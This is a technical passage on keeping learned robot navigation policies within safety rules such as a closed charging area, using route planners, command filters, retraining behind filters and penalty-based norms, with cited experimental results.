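Including the keepout zone in planning prevented most entries, and more flights reached the goal. Adding either check removed most of the remaining entries. The small differences in arrivals between the last four rows could be due to chance. With both checks, the command filter changed only about 6% of commands, so it rarely had to correct a plan. But planning can also cause deadlock. In 15 flights with both checks, the drone never left the start because every plan came too close to the zone.

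When a zone is closed during a run, *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (2026) reroutes warehouse vehicles around it only if they are at least a set number of grid cells away when the closure is announced, because closer vehicles lack the time and space to divert. For the loaded robot at 1 m/s, this minimum distance must exceed the 1.35 m it needs to react and stop. If the robot is closer than the minimum but can still stop, the filter should stop it first, and the planner should then send a new route from where it stands.

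Some systems provide the detour without a full map. In *LP-NavOA* (2026), a separate steering module changes only the heading command sent to a humanoid robot's frozen walking policy. The policy still computes the joint movements, so the robot can turn without a filter overriding them. The module learned from a planner that switched between a temporary waypoint beside the obstacle and the final goal. Training on waypoints alone risked teaching it to replay fixed routes, while training on the final goal alone gave it nothing to steer towards during the detour.

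A detour also fails if the policy turns back as soon as the correction ends. *Visual Foresight for Agentic Reasoning Before Action in Urban Navigation* (2026) addresses this with a vision-language model that previews where a frozen navigation policy's waypoints would lead, revises them if necessary, and keeps an intermediate goal in memory across several steps. For the solvent robot, that goal could be to reach the far end of the service corridor, and the robot would keep it even after the charging-area door was out of view.

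The remedies for the three rules and two related situations are:

| Situation | Remedy without changing the weights | Role of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: closed charging area | Remove the area from routes and intermediate goals | Stop the robot at the edge if it strays |
| Rule 2: person nearby | Slow down along the planned path | Enforce the speed limit |
| Rule 3: preference for the service corridor | Add a cost to the public corridor | None |
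| Pallet left in an aisle | Wait for a set time, then request another route | Hold the robot clear of the pallet |
| Spill or closure during a run | Send a new route, after stopping if the robot is close | Keep the robot out until the new route arrives |

The nearest test of the Rule 1 remedy on a learned navigation policy is in *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA and the robot maker Idealworks. They ran a policy called COMPASS on a real warehouse robot. Its base network uses camera images, the robot's state and information about the route. COMPASS can't plan a route to a distant or hidden goal, but when a global planner supplied one, the robot reached such goals in every trial. Because routes are a normal input for this policy, a detour around a closed zone should disrupt it less than a filter that keeps overriding its commands.

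Like the guided runs with NoMaD, this supports the idea that a planner can redirect a learned policy without making it drive worse. But Abi Hana and colleagues compared whole navigation systems, not a planner with a command filter. A direct test of Rule 1 would run one frozen policy from the same starts with the charging area closed only in the filter, only in the planner, and in both. If the remedy works, the runs with both should have fewer interventions and timeouts than the runs with only the filter, without entering the charging area more often.

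## Training the policy to work with the constraint

If a frozen policy still stops at the door or gets lost in the aisle after the route planner has closed the charging area, the engineer can train it further. Training changes the weights, so the policy no longer stays the same in the first sense. The engineer accepts this to restore the last sense, the robot's success at its task. Routes will also change, because the training is meant to make the policy propose different ones.

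### Learning behind a filter

The simplest method is to leave the filter switched on during reinforcement learning. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can produce a policy as good as the best one that never breaks the rule. The proof requires the filter to replace every command that would take the robot out of the largest possible safe set and pass every other command unchanged.

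The proof compares two ways of choosing a command. Let V(s) be the highest total reward the robot can expect from state s onwards. If a designer chooses only among safe commands, then

V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

If the policy may propose any command and the filter φ corrects it, then

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

Here r is the reward for one step, s′ is the state that follows the executed command, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. The filter turns every proposal into a safe command, so the second maximum can't be higher than the first. It also passes every safe command unchanged, so the second maximum can't be lower. Each equation has exactly one solution, so the two solutions are the same.

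The learning algorithm can treat the filter as part of the environment. When a robot with enough charge proposes turning left into the charging area, the filter blocks the turn, so the robot makes no progress and receives no reward. When it proposes continuing along the aisle, it gets closer to the dispatch bay. Training therefore makes the policy more likely to propose continuing, even though it receives no explicit information about the filter.

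The theorem assumes that every training run starts inside the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the rewards, the filter and the way the world responds to commands stay fixed over time. The algorithm must also converge on ordinary problems of this kind, which usually requires it to try enough different actions. If training stops early with a policy whose reward is within a small amount ε of the best achievable with the filter, the robot's behaviour also earns a reward within ε of that of the best policy that satisfies the constraint.

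The theorem puts no limit on how much worse a policy trained without the filter may do behind it.

The theorem also doesn't cover imperfect filters. If the filter is too strict, training can at best find the best policy it allows. One metre from the charging area, the loaded robot could still brake in time from 0.89 m/s, but the barrier filter with α = 0.4 limits it to 0.4 m/s, and more training cannot recover the difference. If the filter has gaps, the policy may learn to use them, because the shortcut through the charging area still earns reward.

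The theorem also assumes that the policy receives the full state. A camera-based policy may receive the same image whether or not the robot is carrying solvent, but the filter blocks the door in only one of those cases. The engineer should therefore add the load status to the policy's inputs before training.

Oh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car with two driven wheels. The car had to reach a goal among four pillars in one task and drive fast along a circle in the other. In both tasks, it had to stay inside a square wall. One filter used a neural network's estimate of how safe the current state was. The other simulated the proposed command followed by a learned fallback, and accepted the command if the simulated car came safely to rest within 100 steps.

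With the simulating filter, the car broke no rule during training in any of five repetitions. With the estimate-based filter, it broke some, but fewer than under two comparison methods, one that ended a training run at the first violation and one that kept average violations within a budget. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as the comparison policies, and on the circle, those trained with the simulating filter earned clearly more. These results agree with the theorem, but the car's sensors reported walls and pillars separately, so the policy could detect exactly what the filter reacted to. The charging area has no wall around it, so a policy may not be able to detect its boundary in the same way.

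Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2024), in *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, found that a strict filter can hinder training. Their simulated robots navigated by lidar among randomly placed pillars and L-shaped walls. A conventional predictive filter, which kept a fixed distance from the nearest obstacles, prevented every collision. But in the two harder environments, the policy trained with this filter reached fewer goals than policies trained with any other method.

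Dawood and colleagues replaced the fixed distance with penalties for being close to an obstacle, and trained a second policy to adjust those penalties at every step. The robot then reached more goals, with almost no collisions. A site might accept this method for pallets, but it would not be suitable for Rule 1 because it turns a hard constraint into a soft one. For Rule 1, the better remedy is a filter that acts as late as the brakes and the position error allow.

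### A filter in training, in use, or in both

Whether training behind the filter is worth the trouble depends on how it compares with adding the same filter to a finished policy. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for two simulated four-legged robots that play against each other. In one game, each robot tries to reach the opposite end of a small field first. In the other, one attacks and one defends. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

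Wu and colleagues trained four kinds of policy without the filter and tested each with and without it. They trained a fifth with the filter on and left it on in use. All five used the same learning algorithm, network design and training schedule. In the first four rows, each entry gives the result without the filter, then with it.

| How training discouraged violations | Wins, attack and defence | Games without a violation | Wins, race | Games without a violation |
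|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended the run | 68.1 → 46.0% | 69.7 → 69.1% | 56.0 → 51.3% | 84.2 → 87.6% |
| Fixed penalty | 51.4 → 41.6% | 68.9 → 76.6% | 52.8 → 53.5% | 75.9 → 89.2% |
| Budget, enforced at each update | 22.3 → 30.6% | 46.9 → 71.4% | 37.6 → 40.5% | 65.3 → 84.3% |
| Budget, with adjustable penalty | 63.0 → 49.5% | 67.6 → 75.7% | 37.2 → 44.6% | 69.1 → 91.5% |
| Filter in training and use | 77.5% | 87.9% | 76.5% | 90.0% |

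Adding the filter after training made seven of the eight combinations safer, but the robots did not play much better. In the attack game, three of the four combinations won less often. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies had never learned to work with the filter and kept proposing commands that it had to override. The policy trained with the filter in place won most often in both games.

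The gap in the race is large compared with the variation between training runs. In the attack game, the best unfiltered method varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points across five training runs. Even with the filter, about one game in ten included a violation. Against a human opponent, the real robot scored in seven of ten attacks and held out in seven of ten defences, compared with five and six for the best alternative, but ten trials of each are too few to show a reliable difference.

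Keeping the filter in use raises another question, which is whether the trained policy still needs it. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a simulated point robot to reach goals among obstacles, using a barrier filter, an extra reward term, both or neither. The reward term is

min(dh/dt + αh, 0) + exp(−|u_p − u|²/σ²) − 1

where u_p is the proposed command, u is the filter's correction, and dh/dt is the rate at which the proposal would change the distance h to the obstacle. The first part is negative if the proposal breaks the barrier condition. The rest falls from 0 towards −1 as the proposal moves away from the correction. Suppose the policy proposes 1.0 m/s towards the obstacle and the filter allows 0.4 m/s. With Yang and colleagues' value of σ = 0.5, the first part is −0.6 and the rest about −0.76. The robot executes a safe command, but the policy still pays for the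 unsafe proposal.

Each result below is the success rate over 1,000 random layouts.

| Used in training | Filter on at run time | Filter off at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Reward term | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy trained without one. The filter had corrected its unsafe proposals during training without a penalty, so training did little to discourage them. With the filter on, the reward term made no measurable difference.

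Without the filter at run time, nearly all of the benefit came from the reward term. Success rates were 91.9% for the policy trained with the reward term alone and 92.7% for the one trained with both the reward term and the filter, which are too close to tell apart. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion, still without the run-time filter, the gap widened to 87.6% with the reward term alone and 91.7% with both.

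Yang and colleagues then trained a humanoid robot with both additions and ran it without a filter, because noisy position estimates make a run-time filter hard to use on a humanoid. The robot walked around obstacles that its speed commands would have driven it into, and it climbed stairs with steps 0.3 m high, where a policy trained without the additions stumbled. The team demonstrated these behaviors but did not report success rates.

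### Accounting for the filter's corrections

Even a filter that is present throughout training can harm it if the training software incorrectly models how the filter affects a proposal. *SAFTER* isolates this effect with a filter that checks whether a four-legged robot could still stop safely. The filter stays on during both training and use. Training improves the policy by calculating how a small change in its proposal would change the expected reward.

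In the earlier example, the filter cuts a forward speed of 1.0 m/s to 0.4 m/s and leaves a sideways speed of 0.3 m/s alone. If the policy proposes 1.1 m/s forward instead, the robot still drives forward at 0.4 m/s, so the change has no effect. If it proposes 0.4 m/s sideways, the robot moves faster sideways. Exact training accounts for this difference. A common shortcut assumes that any change in the proposal reaches the robot in full, so the policy gets credit for forward speed that the filter has removed.

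The experiments compared the exact method with the shortcut, each with and without a penalty for interventions. All four versions used the same run-time filter. The policy had not been trained on any of the three simulated maps, and each success rate comes from 500 runs.

| Map | Exact, with penalty | Short cut, with penalty | Exact, no penalty | Short cut, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training maps | 98.8% | 89.8% | 95.6% | 76.8% |
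| Narrower passages | 88.6% | 41.6% | 94.4% | 9.0% |
| New obstacle shapes and tighter gaps | 61.4% | 6.2% | 76.2% | 2.0% |

The shortcut did moderate harm in the training building and ruined the policy on the hardest map, so an engineer who tested only in the training building could miss the fault. With the shortcut, the penalty raised success on every map. With the exact method, the penalty raised success on the easiest map but lowered it on the other two. A policy that avoids interventions above all else may give up useful routes past obstacles, which is another reason not to treat a low intervention share as the goal.

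This is consistent with the theorem of Oh and colleagues, in which the policy needs no information about the filter, because the recorded data differ. In the theorem, the software records the command that the policy proposed and the result that followed, so the data already include the filter's effect. SAFTER records the executed command instead. Either approach can work, but an engineer who records executed commands has to account for how the filter turned the proposed command into the executed one when calculating the training update.

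On real robots, SAFTER succeeded in 73.3% of 30 runs on one map and 76.7% of 30 on another. The best competing method on each map reached 63.3% and 16.7%, respectively. The difference on the first map, 22 runs against 19, could be chance, but the difference on the second is too large for that.

Even with the filter on, 38.6% of runs on the hardest simulated map ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the boundary wall. SAFTER's proof applies to a simplified robot that the filter corrects continuously, while the tested robot has legs and receives a new command ten times a second. A site would need a filter with a far lower failure rate for its charging area.

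### Varied demonstrations

Policies such as ViNT learned from recorded drives, without any reward, so an engineer can't simply continue training them with a safety filter running. Huang and colleagues changed the training data instead. In their robot-arm tests, an obstacle always blocked the direct path, and π0.5 rarely succeeded with a filter that prevented every collision. To fix this, they trained each policy without the filter, on 50 ordinary demonstrations per task plus 150 of one of three kinds.

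The first kind repeated the ordinary direct motion. In the second, the operator completed the task along paths that were curved or shifted left or right, with no obstacle present. In the third, an obstacle blocked the way and the operator went over it or around either side. The table shows safe success with the filter on, over 20 runs per entry.

| Added demonstrations | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T N1.5, sponge | GR00T N1.5, drawer |
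|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, no obstacle | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Paths around an obstacle | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

Huang and colleagues describe the improvement as a rise from 0% to as much as 90%. The 0% is for the ordinary policies without a filter, which hit the obstacle every time. Under the same filter, the gain to 90% is smaller but still large, starting from 5% for one model and 40% for the other.

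Varied demonstrations help because they cover the places a safety filter pushes the robot to. If every demonstration follows the same line, the policy has no example of what to do 10 cm to the left of it. Demonstrations that pass through that point and go on to finish the task give the policy something to copy.

Huang and colleagues express this as a distance between distributions. Let p₀ describe how often the arm is in each state during ordinary demonstrations, p₁ the same for the added ones, and q the same for runs under the filter. If the added demonstrations make up a share β of the data, then

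distance(mixed data, q) ≤ (1 − β) · distance(p₀, q) + β · distance(p₁, q)

So if the added demonstrations are closer to the filtered runs than the ordinary ones are, mixing them in brings the training data closer too. If the added demonstrations make up 75% of the mix (β = 0.75) and are 0.5 away, while the ordinary ones are 0.9 away, the mixed data is at most 0.6 away. Demonstrations that vary in some irrelevant way would not meet the condition of being closer. Better coverage also doesn't prove that the policy will succeed.

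Further tests support the explanation. With the same total number of demonstrations, safe success on the sponge task rose as the operator used one, two and then three ways around the obstacle. With only 50 added demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 still reached 60% and 50% safe success with the two varied sets, compared with 5%. Some of the benefit carried over between tasks. When Huang and colleagues combined 100 obstacle-avoiding sponge demonstrations with 100 ordinary drawer demonstrations, π0.5 closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs, up from 5%.

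For the solvent robot, the equivalent would be drives that start off-centre or at an angle, pass the charging-area door on both sides of the aisle, and stop and restart along the way. A driver could record these without the filter or any solvent on board. But the evidence comes from robot arms working at a table, where the goal stays in view. A delivery robot can end up in an aisle where nothing in the camera image shows the way, and varied drives near the door won't help it there.

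### Norms trained in through penalties

Normative restraining bolts use no filter. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler adapted the technique to neural networks and tested it on Pac-Man. For each norm, an engineer writes a temporal-logic formula that describes a violation, such as "at some point, the robot is loaded and inside the charging area". Software turns the formula into a small state machine that tracks the run. The policy receives the machine's current state as an input, and each violation subtracts a fixed penalty from the policy's reward.

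The baseline policy, trained without the rule against eating ghosts, ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. Under the rule, the average fell to 0.009 with one learning algorithm and 0.005 with another, over 20 policies that each played 10,000 games. Pac-Man also won slightly more often than before. These averages still amount to one ghost in about 110 or 210 games. At one violation per 110 deliveries, a robot making 100 deliveries a day would enter the charging area almost daily.

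The penalties work well for duties that a check on single actions can't enforce. One norm required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. The baseline missed this deadline in 73% of games and the trained policy in 6%. Another norm required Pac-Man to pause for a turn after eating a forbidden ghost, and the trained policy almost always did. A site could train a robot the same way to return a drum before the end of a shift.

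Choosing the penalties is difficult. When Neufeld and colleagues combined the deadline with the ban on eating ghosts, too high a penalty for eating ghosts made the policy miss the deadline more often. Strict priorities can keep a policy from doing its task at all, since a self-driving car that puts avoiding collisions above everything else will stay parked.

They therefore searched for suitable penalties by trial and error, testing 100 combinations for each set of norms and training five policies for each combination. Training one policy for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core, so training all 500 policies for that long would take about 2,500 core-hours. The site would have to repeat the search whenever a new rule changed the balance between the existing ones.

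### Deciding whether to retrain

A frozen policy with a separate filter suits rules that change often. If the charging area moves, somebody edits the map and the filter immediately enforces the new boundary. A policy that has learned to avoid the old charging area may keep avoiding that floor after it opens up, and may try to drive through the new area. The filter will still keep the robot out, but the timeouts may return.

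Training on many layouts reduces this problem if the policy can detect the closed zones. SAFTER's policy handled new maps well enough to be useful because it could detect obstacles with lidar. A charging area doesn't reflect laser light, so an engineer would have to add artificial lidar readings along its edge. The policy could then learn to go around any zone marked this way, and a new site might need only a new map.

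The amount of training also depends on the filter. Oh and colleagues trained their learned fallback for 2 million simulated steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for each task. Several tasks can share such a filter, but a new rule requires a new one. The braking formula for Rule 1 needs no training.

For hard constraints, the evidence is against removing the filter once the policy has learned the rule. On its training maps, SAFTER's policy succeeded in 99.7% of runs with the filter and 95.1% without it. Huang and colleagues' π0.5 policies never hit the obstacle with the filter on. Without it, they avoided a familiar obstacle in 80% of runs after training on varied paths and in 65% after training on paths around an obstacle. With unfamiliar obstacles, the figures fell to 50% and 35%.

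For Rules 1 and 2, the filter should therefore stay on, and training is meant to make its interventions less disruptive. For Rule 3, an occasional trip through the public corridor is acceptable, so a policy trained with a suitable penalty could follow that rule without an overlay.

Retraining also makes much of the earlier testing obsolete. The engineer has to repeat the paired runs with the new weights, looking first at the starting points from which the old policy reached the goal without breaking a rule. Runs with the filter's corrections disabled show whether the new policy has come to depend on them, and a drum of water can replace the solvent in these runs. A filter that relies only on the map and the brakes needs no redesign, but the filter Marzari and colleagues built from a policy's own unsafe behaviour would have to be recomputed.

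Training the policy for loaded trips can change how the robot drives when empty, so the empty robot needs testing too. The site can avoid the extra testing by keeping both sets of weights. It then uses the old policy whenever the load record confirms that the robot is empty, and the new policy for all other trips. The old policy's test results remain valid for the trips it drives.
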